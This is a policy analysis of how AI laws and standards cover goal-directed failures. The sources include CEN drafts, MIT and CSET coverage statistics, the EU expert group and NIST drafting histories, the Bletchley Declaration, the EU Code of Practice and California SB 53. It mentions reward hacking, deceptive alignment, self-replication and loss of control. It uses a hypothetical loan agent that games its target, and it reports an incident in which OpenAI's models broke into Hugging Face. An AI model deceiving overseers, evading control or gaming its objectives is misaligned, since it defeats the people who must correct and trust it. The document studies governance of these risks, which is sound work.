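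Several CEN drafts have since gone out for comment. *prEN 18286*, on quality management, went out on 30 October 2025 and is listed for publication on 31 January 2027. *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, followed on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft most relevant to Article 9, came out the same month. *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, went out on 28 May 2026, over fifteen months late. The listings mark the cybersecurity and logging drafts as "Not Harmonized", so neither yet gives a presumption of conformity.

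Work on robustness is much further behind. The committee had planned to cover it together with accuracy in the second part of a framework on trustworthiness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, still titles that part "Accuracy and robustness", but its description is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the same part as "Transparency". Accuracy and robustness are now separate parts, and DIN dates the start of both projects to 4 August 2026.

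That was two days after most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties would then apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

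The part of the European framework that will define robustness is therefore at an early stage. If its drafters copy "maintain its level of performance" from ISO/IEC 22989, the loan agent will probably pass. They could instead borrow "consistent intended behaviour" from that standard's definition of reliability, but they would then have to work out how to test for it.

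## How often policy documents mention goal-directed failures

A close reading of a few standards and laws can show how an agent with the wrong goal might satisfy a definition. Finding out how often policy documents omit such failures requires checking hundreds of documents and recording which risks each one mentions. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's CSET have done this with the help of a language model, and found that very few US federal documents on AI mention systems that pursue goals of their own. Their figures are less useful for explaining why.

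### The AGORA archive

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that researchers at CSET and Purdue University opened in July 2024. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that a text qualifies only if it addresses AI "directly and substantively". Passing mentions are not enough, nor are references to AI in the findings that often open a US bill. The text need not use the words "artificial intelligence", so rules on self-driving vehicles can qualify.

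AGORA generally excludes laws older than modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. For example, it leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include new guidance on applying that Act to discriminatory algorithms. By the same rule, it would leave out the 1974 law that makes US lenders give reasons for refusing credit. The archive therefore shows what officials have written about AI but omits some of the laws that bind companies using it.

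Some very long laws contain only a few passages on AI. The main example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. AGORA's staff divide such laws into sections and store each relevant section as a separate document.

Staff also tag every document with codes for the risks it covers. When two pairs of annotators separately tagged the same 21 documents, they generally agreed well, though much less on some codes than on others. The risk codes are adapted from NIST's framework, whose list of what makes AI trustworthy has no heading for AI that pursues the wrong goals, so counting documents on that subject requires a different list of codes.

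### How a language model scored the documents

The MIT researchers used a list of 24 risks from a project that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. One entry is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its description lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as possible causes, so it corresponds closely to goal-directed failure. The entry is a little broader, because it also covers systems that act against ethical standards.

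Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted the method on more than 950 documents from AGORA. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each risk, the model gives a document one of three scores:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures against it
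- 3 if it sets out concrete measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph

A document scores 2 or 3 only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a rule requiring banks to be able to switch off an automated lending system would score 1 for wrong goals unless it linked the switch to the danger that the system might pursue a goal of its own. General duties of human oversight do not count here, though they might well help against an agent with the wrong goal. The scores show whether drafters named the problem, which is the right measure for a dispute about vocabulary but not for judging how well people are protected.

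### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

The most detailed results come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026). The paper covers the 684 documents in AGORA that came from US federal authorities and whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, it calculates breadth, the share of all documents that mention the risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that reach a score of 3.

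Breadth, the share of the 684 documents that mentioned a risk, was 5.6% (38 documents) for wrong goals and 38.2% (261 documents) for lack of capability or robustness. Depth, the share of those documents that scored 3 rather than 2, was similar for the two risks, at 26.3% (10 of 38) for wrong goals and 27.2% (71 of 261) for lack of capability or robustness.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with concrete measures | Depth |
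|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
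| Inequality and poorer jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |

About seven times as many documents propose concrete measures on robustness as on wrong goals (71 against 10). Nearly all of this difference arises because more documents mention robustness in the first place (261 against 38). Most documents never mention wrong goals, but those that do propose concrete measures about as often as those that mention robustness.

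The depth figure for wrong goals rests on only ten documents. If the model had scored two of them lower, depth would be 21%, and if it had scored three others higher, it would be 34%. Hung and colleagues mark risks with 34 or fewer mentions as having small numbers, and wrong goals are just above that cutoff. It is therefore safer to call the two depths roughly similar than to rely on the difference of one percentage point.

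### Fellowships, defence acts and failed bills

A breadth of 5.6% looks very low partly because many of these documents have no reason to discuss how AI systems fail. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of which came from defence authorisation acts. One law allowed grants for teaching subjects including AI to young people in an officer training programme, and another told the Coast Guard to assess uncrewed vessels. The documents that Hung and colleagues studied include a flood research fellowship that has AI as one possible topic and no reason to mention reward hacking.

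If half of the 684 documents were of this kind and mentioned neither wrong goals nor robustness, the share of the remaining documents mentioning each would double, to 11% for wrong goals and 76% for robustness. About seven times as many documents would still mention robustness as wrong goals.

The mix of documents probably favours robustness, though. People drafting a narrow section on buying drones or building test facilities can easily ask for reliable equipment, but they have less reason to discuss what goal the equipment might learn. In the 147 enacted laws, the most common risk-related concepts were security, reliability and safety, in that order. The Emerging Technology Observatory thinks security came first because of the number of defence documents. Military buyers have long wanted equipment that withstands attack and bad conditions, and they would have asked for it even if every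 drafter had known all the meanings of "robust".

Hung and colleagues also give every document the same weight. An executive order that applies to the whole government counts once, and so does the flood fellowship. A defence act counts once for each section that AGORA stores separately. A broad document about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals could matter more than dozens of narrow ones but would hardly change the percentage.

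The sample also mixes laws with proposals. In the wider archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of the documents written as binding law had been enacted, 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. If the same share applied to the 38 federal documents that mention wrong goals, about 16 would have been enacted, and perhaps four of the ten with concrete measures. This matters little for studying vocabulary, because failed bills record their drafters' concerns as well as enacted ones do. But the 5.6% figure may considerably overstate how much federal law deals with the problem.

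### Errors in the scoring

The language model also makes mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that it tends to record coverage of a risk where a document merely uses the language of governance. The Initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, warned that the count for "governance failure" was unreliable because the model did not interpret the term well enough. The instructions that Hung and colleagues describe now tell the model not to count a document that sets up a committee unless the document explains how such arrangements might fail. A systematic check of the scores was still under way after the update of spring 2026, and the original comparison of the model with people covered only six documents.

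False positives matter most for risks that are rarely mentioned. If the model reported wrong goals in 2% of the documents that never mention them, about 13 of the 38 mentions it counted would be false, and the true number would be about 25. The same error rate would lower the count for robustness only from 261 to about 252. If the model instead missed a quarter of the real mentions of wrong goals and made no other errors, the true number would be about 51.

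Either error would change the 5.6%, but neither is nearly large enough to close the gap between 38 and 261. The ranking would change only if the model's errors were very lopsided.

### Risks with clear names and risks without

If ambiguous words kept goal-directed failures out of policy documents, risks with clear names should appear more often. Drafters can understand "environmental harm" without knowing any AI research, and no research community uses the phrase for a different problem. Yet it appears in 38 documents, the same number as wrong goals, and only two of the documents that mention it set out concrete measures. Increased inequality and poorer jobs appear in 36. Federal drafters therefore leave out some clearly named risks just as often as wrong goals.

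Privacy, by contrast, appears in 184 documents even though it has two meanings, perhaps because lawmakers had been writing about it long before they wrote about AI. Slattery and colleagues use it as an example of one word that covers different risks, because it can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance.

These comparisons count against a strong version of the claim about vocabulary, because they show that an ambiguous word is neither necessary for a low count nor enough to produce one. But two risks can have the same low count for different reasons. A drafter might leave the emissions of data centres to general environmental law, which AGORA excludes, but there is no comparable older law on reward hacking. Hung and colleagues suggest that socioeconomic and environmental risks are rare because people disagree about them and because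 so many parties are involved. That explanation doesn't fit reward hacking very well, since few people dispute that it is undesirable. Confusion over words could still have contributed to the low count for reward hacking and not to the one for environmental risks.

Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents. This category covers AI systems' abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, developing weapons or spreading copies of themselves. It partly overlaps with goal-directed failures because it includes harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people. Slattery and colleagues first put dangerous capabilities in the same category as wrong goals, then separated them because capabilities concern what a system can do rather than how it behaves.

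The original, wider category, which also includes dangerous capabilities, would give a much higher figure. The number of documents mentioning wrong goals or dangerous capabilities would be between 123, if all 38 documents on wrong goals also mentioned dangerous capabilities, and 161, if none did. The category's breadth would therefore be between 18% and 24%. Federal drafters had taken up some of alignment researchers' concerns, mainly those that also involve weapons and cyberattacks. Government departments already existed to deal with those threats, but none had the job of finding out what goal a model had learned.

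A better test would be whether the 261 documents that mention robustness mention wrong goals less often than the others do, as they should if drafters thought robustness already covered wrong goals. If the two topics were unrelated, about 38% of the 38 documents on wrong goals, or 14 or 15, would also mention robustness. A much lower number would suggest that one topic took the place of the other, while a higher number would suggest that people who think carefully about one kind of failure tend to think of the other too. Hung and colleagues publish totals for each risk but not this overlap, though somebody could count it from the scores of individual documents in MIT's online map.

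Even the overlap would be imperfect evidence, because the model scores topics, not what drafters meant by their words. If a bill used "robust" in the wide sense of the 2015 research priorities, the model would probably put it under robustness, and confusion over the word's meaning would not show up in the count.

### Documents outside the federal sample

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) announced an update that covers more than 1,000 AGORA documents, including some from other countries. The five risks with the widest coverage were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, compromise of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five with the narrowest were the welfare of AI systems, interactions between several AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Wrong goals are in neither group.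 This broadly agrees with the federal results but only weakly confirms them, because most of the documents are the same. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself warns against treating the archive as representative of the world.

The sample includes only federal documents, and US states may differ. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects that included rogue AI systems. The sample also ends about six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether such incidents changed what drafters write.

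A much smaller survey, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), produced almost the opposite ranking. Franklin chose 21 prominent instruments, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the safety policies of several AI companies, and scored each one against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Among the eight categories of risk, "alignment and control" had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

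The choice of documents probably explains most of the difference. Franklin selected instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which excluded documents on subjects such as flood fellowships. Voluntary company policies also raise the average. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. The alignment and control category covers more than wrong goals, and Franklin alone chose and scored the instruments. Franklin also found almost nothing in any of the 21 instruments on monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its overseers' aims.

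Documents specifically about advanced AI models seem to mention alignment fairly often, while those about AI in farming, defence procurement or education rarely do. Franklin thinks coverage depends on what institutions can already do. Companies already test their models and publish the results, so rules about testing are easy to write. The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and how easily it fits established regulatory concepts.

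### How often research frameworks name the same risk

Drafters might also have left out wrong goals because few researchers listed them. The AI Risk Repository lets us check this, because it applies the same 24 categories to published lists of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues found these lists through a systematic search and expert recommendations, and excluded any that covered only one kind of risk or one industry. The 2026 edition covers 74 documents, mostly academic papers and preprints, with some reports from governments and other organisations.

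The March 2025 edition covered 65 documents, and 48% of the frameworks mentioned AI systems that pursue their own goals. The next table compares these shares with those for the federal documents.

| Risk | Share of research frameworks | Share of federal documents | First share ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 5.6% | 8.6 |
| Inequality and poorer jobs | 41% | 5.3% | 7.8 |
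| Environmental harm | 38% | 5.6% | 6.8 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 23.8% | 1.4 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | 48.5% | 0.8 |

Researchers named wrong goals almost as often as robustness, whereas federal drafters mentioned robustness about seven times as often as wrong goals. Part of the difference arises because research frameworks are meant to be broad. They cover 8 of the 24 risks on average, while federal documents average fewer than 4, so a typical risk should be about twice as common in the frameworks. The actual ratio for wrong goals is more than four times as large as that expected ratio.

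The ratios for inequality and environmental harm are nearly as high, even though their names are clear. If ambiguity had been a major additional obstacle, the ratio for wrong goals should be much further above these two. It is the highest of the seven, so ambiguity could have had a modest effect. But ten more federal documents on wrong goals would lower the ratio to 6.8, the same as for environmental harm.

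The 48% figure does not show that half of all AI researchers worry about wrong goals, because experts recommended some of the frameworks, and in the 2026 edition more of them came from Google DeepMind, which does a lot of alignment research, than from any other organisation. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code every risk separately would have reduced errors. The repository also doesn't cleanly separate research from policy, since it includes a NIST document on generative AI and a framework from a Chinese standards committee.

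The comparison does show that the problem was easy to find in the literature. A drafter who picked two of the 65 frameworks at random would have had about a 73% chance (1 − 0.52²) of finding wrong goals listed in at least one. This applies mainly to recent drafters, because 93% of the documents in the 2026 edition appeared after 2020. Someone writing a defence bill in 2020 would have had far fewer such lists to consult.

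## What drafts and comments show about why passages were dropped

By the early 2020s, researchers had described goal-directed failures often enough that a curious drafter could find them, but this does not show that any particular drafter did. Drafts are better evidence, because if an early version describes such a failure and the final version does not, the writers knew about the problem and somebody decided to remove the description. Their other edits and later comments may show why.

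### The European guidelines before and after

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. It received more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary, but the AI Act builds on the group's work. Smuha (2019) notes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that several of the group's members also sat on the expert group behind the OECD's principles.

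In the draft, the group listed five critical concerns about AI. The first four were identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, "Potential longer-term concerns", covered things that still seemed very distant: artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements and act on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but could do very great harm.

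A footnote explained that an AGI might develop a more powerful successor, which might develop another, with no guarantee that the original goals would survive. The system could therefore "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in. This is a goal-directed failure, like the loan agent's refinancing, but more futuristic.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
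|---|---|---|
| Position of the longer-term concerns | First chapter, on ethical purpose | Closing section of examples |
| AGI, artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents | In the main text, with a footnote on each | Together in one footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic |
| How AGI might come to have the wrong goals | A short explanation | No explanation |
| Why AI should be robust | A lack of "technological mastery" can cause unintentional harm | AI systems can cause unintentional harm, so they should be robust both technically and socially |

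The final version keeps a short paragraph on longer-term concerns but drops the explanation of how a system might lose its intended goals. Its readers learn that some experts worry about AGI, but not what they are worried about. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, slightly overstates the cut in reporting that the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely, leaving only a hint in a footnote.

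### An argument that lasted until the final hour

Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes that no subject prompted as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents. The members argued about them until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents could count as such risks. The public comments were divided in the same way.

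The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger complained about the result more openly than any other member. In slides dated 19 March, the day of that last meeting, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines strongly dominated by industry. In a newspaper article published in April, and partly reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that they "ignore long-term risks", although he also thought them the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019), who was not a member, recalls working with Metzinger on some passages towards the end of the process, none of which reached the final version.

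Smuha and Metzinger both had reason to slant their accounts, because she was defending a process she had coordinated and he had lost the argument. They disagree about how good the process was, but both describe a group that knew about long-term risks and could not agree on what to write, rather than one that misunderstood a word.

Metzinger blames industry for much of what went wrong, but his evidence is better for a different deletion, the removal of the term "red lines". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their examples included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic face recognition and AI in disguise. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives pushed to remove the term from the whole document, and it did disappear. But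 none of those examples is about a system with the wrong goal.

Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest resistance to including long-term risks came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. This fits Smuha's recollection that the division over AGI often did not follow the lines between companies, universities and campaign groups. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives among the 52 members, including those from lobbying associations. They count only four ethics experts, and ten consumer and civil rights organisations with a seat. The companies may well have welcomed a shorter passage, but no account describes them as leading the effort to shorten it.

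The group's rules also favoured members who objected strongly, because it was supposed to adopt its documents by consensus and vote only if that failed. A passage that nearly everyone could accept might therefore still have to be dropped. If each of the 52 members independently had a 5% chance of refusing to sign because of a passage, the chance that nobody refused would be 0.95⁵², or about 7%. Members had the right to attach a dissenting opinion instead, but none did, and Metzinger signed like the rest.

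The group also had little time, with six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, and it met in person only nine times. Smuha notes that another of the Commission's expert groups also had nine months but only nine members. Under such a tight deadline, shortening a disputed passage is much easier than rewriting it until 52 members agree.

### Did the European group misunderstand the words?

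Some members used the same words differently. Smuha gives the example of "bias", which has different connotations for computer scientists and ethicists, and writes that the members gradually found a shared language. She does not mention a similar problem with "robust" or "safe".

The group also noticed and replaced an ambiguous word. Its draft used "explicability" instead of the usual "explainability" because the group wanted a term that covered both intelligible systems and accountable people. It took this usage from a 2018 article by Floridi and others, so here too a definition came from an expert's own work. The draft's explanation of the principle covers audits, informed consent and the factors behind a decision, which is roughly what the FAccT community asks for. Klöver and Fanta praise the final version for being unusually concrete on such matters, but Metzinger wrote that it used rhetoric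 to gloss over the difficulties of explainability.

"Robust" took on a broader meaning between the two versions. In December, the group justified robustness by pointing to poor technical mastery, and by April it had added the social side. It also merged its robustness and safety requirements into one, "technical robustness and safety", which covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Readers of that list are unlikely to think first of reward hacking, which gives the claim about vocabulary some support.

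But this does not explain why the members cut the passage on AGI, which had never been under robustness or safety. It was in another chapter, among the ethical concerns, and they fought over it there. They might have thought the wider idea of robustness already covered it, but no account of the meetings mentions that argument.

A different misunderstanding probably mattered more. The draft's longer-term section begins with the reassurance that current AI still needs people "to precisely specify its targets". Many alignment researchers would say that this need is the source of the problem. The loan agent's target is very precise, and it leads the agent to refinance bad loans. Two years before the draft, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the same problem in ordinary machine learning.

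The group instead presented wrong goals as a hazard of self-improving AGI and listed them next to artificial consciousness. This gave any member who doubted that machines would ever be conscious, or generally intelligent, good reason to object to the whole section. The five critical concerns did not include programs that already scored well without doing the intended task, a problem that would have been much harder to call unrealistic.

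Disagreement over whether the risk was real best explains why this passage was dropped. The draft made the disagreement worse by linking a problem researchers could already demonstrate to several they could not.

### What the IEEE versions can and cannot show

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had given the subject much more space. In 2016 it published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its recommendations on the ethics of autonomous systems. The fourth of the eight committee sections covered the safety and beneficence of AGI and superintelligence. It took up 7 of the committees' 80 pages, as many as the general principles, compared with 12 for autonomous weapons.

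The second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared in December 2017. Explore AI Ethics (2017) outlines its contents, which still include a chapter on AGI and superintelligence under the same title. The first technical issue in that chapter concerns systems that become more capable, meaning they can act with more autonomy in more domains. Other parts of the document cover familiar AI ethics topics, such as poor documentation, a lack of independent review and the use of black-box components. Several hundred people from six continents took part in the initiative, according to the 2017 summary of the document.

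At least one large ethics project treated alignment as part of its subject, which counts against the idea that ethics and alignment researchers had never heard of each other. The project also had some effect on policy, since the European proposal for "safety" in the transatlantic list came from its glossary.

The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* opens with general principles, classical ethics, well-being and affective computing, the study of machines that recognise or imitate emotions. AGI is no longer the fourth topic, but the new order does not show that anybody rejected the subject, let alone misunderstood it.

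IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces outsiders' submissions on the second version exactly as they arrived, so it shows what people asked for. Explaining why a committee changed something also requires its replies or an account from someone who was there, as in the European case. Without either, the IEEE versions are good evidence of what the drafters knew but very weak evidence of why they changed anything.

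### The definition that NIST rewrote in 2024

NIST's case is closer to the dispute about vocabulary, because the change was to a definition. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the agency to write a generative AI companion to its risk management framework, covering models that produce text, images and other content. The call for comments on the draft (NIST, 2024) set a deadline of 2 June, and the agency approved the final text 53 days later, on 25 July. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the same main title as the 2023 framework, so it is easier to recognise by its other name, the generative AI profile.

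Both versions contain a risk called "Human-AI Configuration", about how people and AI systems work together. JD Supra's legal summary, *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*, gives the earlier definition. Under that definition, a bad arrangement could lead people to avoid useful systems, rely on them too much or treat them as human. It could also lead to "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and to deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by the AI system.

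The July definition still covers aversion, over-reliance, treating systems as human and emotional entanglement, but it doesn't mention goals or deceptive behaviour. The earlier definition would have covered the loan agent, whose goal the bank specified badly, but this one does not.

### Tidying, or a decision about scope?

Ordinary editing explains some of this. NIST reworded several other risks at the same time. It added hateful content to "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" and broadened environmental harm to cover running models as well as training them. The agency was also clearly trying to make the document shorter and neater. The draft suggested about 400 actions to developers, according to CIO Dive, and NIST counts just over 200 in the final version.

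The new definition is also more consistent. Every problem it now lists concerns how people respond to the system, whether they avoid it, rely on it too much or become attached to it. The two dropped items, badly specified goals and deceptive behaviour, concern the system itself. An editor who wanted a consistent list would have had good reason to remove them.

That explains why they were dropped from this heading but not why they don't appear under another. The final profile defines eleven more risks, and none of those definitions mentions a system that pursues the wrong goal. The closest is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content that may leave users "misled or deceived". NIST attributes this to generative models producing outputs that statistically resemble their training data. That explanation fits a model that invents a court case, but it does not fit very well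 with one that hides a mistake from the people checking its work.

NIST also limited the profile to risks for which there was already empirical evidence, leaving out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced future systems. If the drafters considered misaligned goals and deception speculative, this rule would explain the deletion. In 2024 it would have been reasonable to call loss of control speculative, but not badly specified goals, because experimenters had been publishing examples of them for years.

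NIST did not apply the rule strictly either. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future". It cites research in which language models were only minimally more helpful than a search engine for planning a biological attack, and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities described are beyond existing tools. NIST still included the risk and recommended continuing to monitor it.

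The same treatment would have suited misaligned goals. Chemical and nuclear threats may have been handled differently because the president's order had addressed them by name and whole government departments already worked on them. Federal documents in general mention these threats more often than misaligned goals.

Ignorance is not a good explanation. The draft had named the problem, and in a footnote to the final text NIST suggests grouping its risks in the same way as the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which discusses loss of control among the risks from malfunctions. NIST's own group of malfunctions consists of confabulation, dangerous recommendations, privacy, bias and problems with components from other suppliers. (The footnote still uses the old name for dangerous content, so the editors seem to have been in a hurry.)

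### Where vocabulary may have played a part

The wording of the April definition hints at real confusion. Alignment researchers usually trace a badly specified goal to how developers train a system, before anyone uses it. NIST's draft described it as a possible result of how people and systems interact. The drafters may have taken "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what a user wants and what the system delivers, as it often does in everyday English. If so, the phrase added little to a list about poor cooperation between people and machines, and an editor could cut it without thinking anything important was lost.

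"Deceptive behaviors" may also have been dropped because the phrase could make AI systems sound human, since many people take deception to require an intention. Some commenters made this objection to "hallucination" and "fabrication", and NIST agreed in a footnote that making AI systems sound human was itself a risk. But those comments concerned false content, and nothing connects them to this deletion. If the objection was the reason, a dispute about words removed a goal-directed failure from an official definition.

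Both possibilities are about "misalignment" and "deception", not "robustness", "safety" or "explainability". They would still support a weaker version of the claim, that editors are more likely to drop a risk if its name means something else to them.

It is less likely that the passages were dropped because the right people were absent. Someone put goals and deception into the draft, and NIST had advice from a public working group of 2,500 members that anyone could join. Still, two of the eight staff members and guest researchers NIST thanks by name, Elham Tabassi and Reva Schwartz, also worked on the transatlantic glossary, and their own publications were about attacks and bias.

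Although the working group had a broad membership, NIST limited its agenda to four topics: governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. The suggested actions mostly follow those topics. Members could have raised wrong goals under testing, but none of the four topics was specifically about them.

Scope and editing together best explain why NIST removed the two items. Scope was probably more important, because editing alone would have moved them instead. This judgement is less secure than the one about the European case, where people who were present have described the argument. NIST's overview of the risks does not mention the change. A comment that asked for the deletion, or a drafter's explanation of it, could easily change this conclusion.

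## Documents that do name loss of control

Between 2023 and 2025, officials in Europe, America and Asia adopted texts that mention AI escaping human control, sometimes on the same page as "safety", "fairness" or "explainability". These texts include some of the best-known documents that use such ambiguous words. They are evidence against the idea that the ambiguity kept goal-directed failures out of policy, because if it had, documents that use those words should leave such failures out.

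### From Bletchley to Brussels

In November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The declaration lists safety, fairness, transparency and explainability among the matters that governments need to address. A separate paragraph on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, names deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible sources of substantial risk.

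The phrase is clumsy, but it describes a goal-directed failure fairly well, because it can apply without an attacker or a broken part. The Declaration isn't binding, though. The governments resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed the topics of the coming summit as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms".

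The longer phrase went into EU law. *Recital 110* of the AI Act repeats fifteen consecutive words of the Declaration. It cites "international approaches" without naming any, but the match is too long to be a coincidence. A recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duties by itself. This one explains what the Act means by systemic risks, which the Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce.

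Recital 110 also covers bias and discrimination, so one paragraph contains the main concerns of both FAccT and alignment researchers. Yet the Act's Article 15 sets out duties on robustness without mentioning systems that pursue the wrong goals. At least some of the Act's negotiators must have known about that problem by the time they finished.

The two parts of the Act probably treat loss of control differently more because of what they regulate than because of their vocabulary. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, and a provider can test each of them against its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the legislators started instead from systemic risk, which the Act ties to the abilities of the most advanced models. "Systemic risk" is hardly clearer than "robustness", so they evidently did not need precise language to include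 loss of control.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes into much more detail. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* have to consider four specified risks. One is loss of control, which the Code defines as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

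The Code cites recital 110 and clearly takes some of its wording from it. "Alignment with human intent" becomes "misalignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models become "self-replication" and the autonomous creation of AI models. The Code adds deception, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. It gives bias a smaller place than the recital does. It lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk, and companies must draw on risks to non-discrimination when they list risks of their own, but bias is not one of the four risks the Code specifies.

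The Code also widens the security term "insider threat", which usually refers to a disgruntled employee or a spy, to include hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying itself out of secure storage. A reader trained only in computer security would therefore find one kind of goal-directed failure under a familiar heading.

The experts who chaired the drafting describe the Code as voluntary. A company may meet the Act's duties in another way, but it cannot opt out of them. The chairs expected those duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The bank with the loan agent would not be among them, because the chapter covers companies that provide advanced models, not customers that build systems from them.

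### Duties and thresholds in California

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, is binding. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a company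 that breaks the publication and reporting rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

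These thresholds exclude much of what alignment researchers study. If the loan agent cost its bank $10,000 per customer, it would have to make bad loans to 100,000 customers in a single incident to reach $1 billion, and it would also have to evade somebody's control.

OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. The provision on deception might apply, but a regulator would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. So Tyler Johnston's view that US transparency laws would not cover such incidents looks plausible, at least for the duty to report them. SB 53 does cover models that a company uses only internally, by requiring large developers to send state officials regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from that use.

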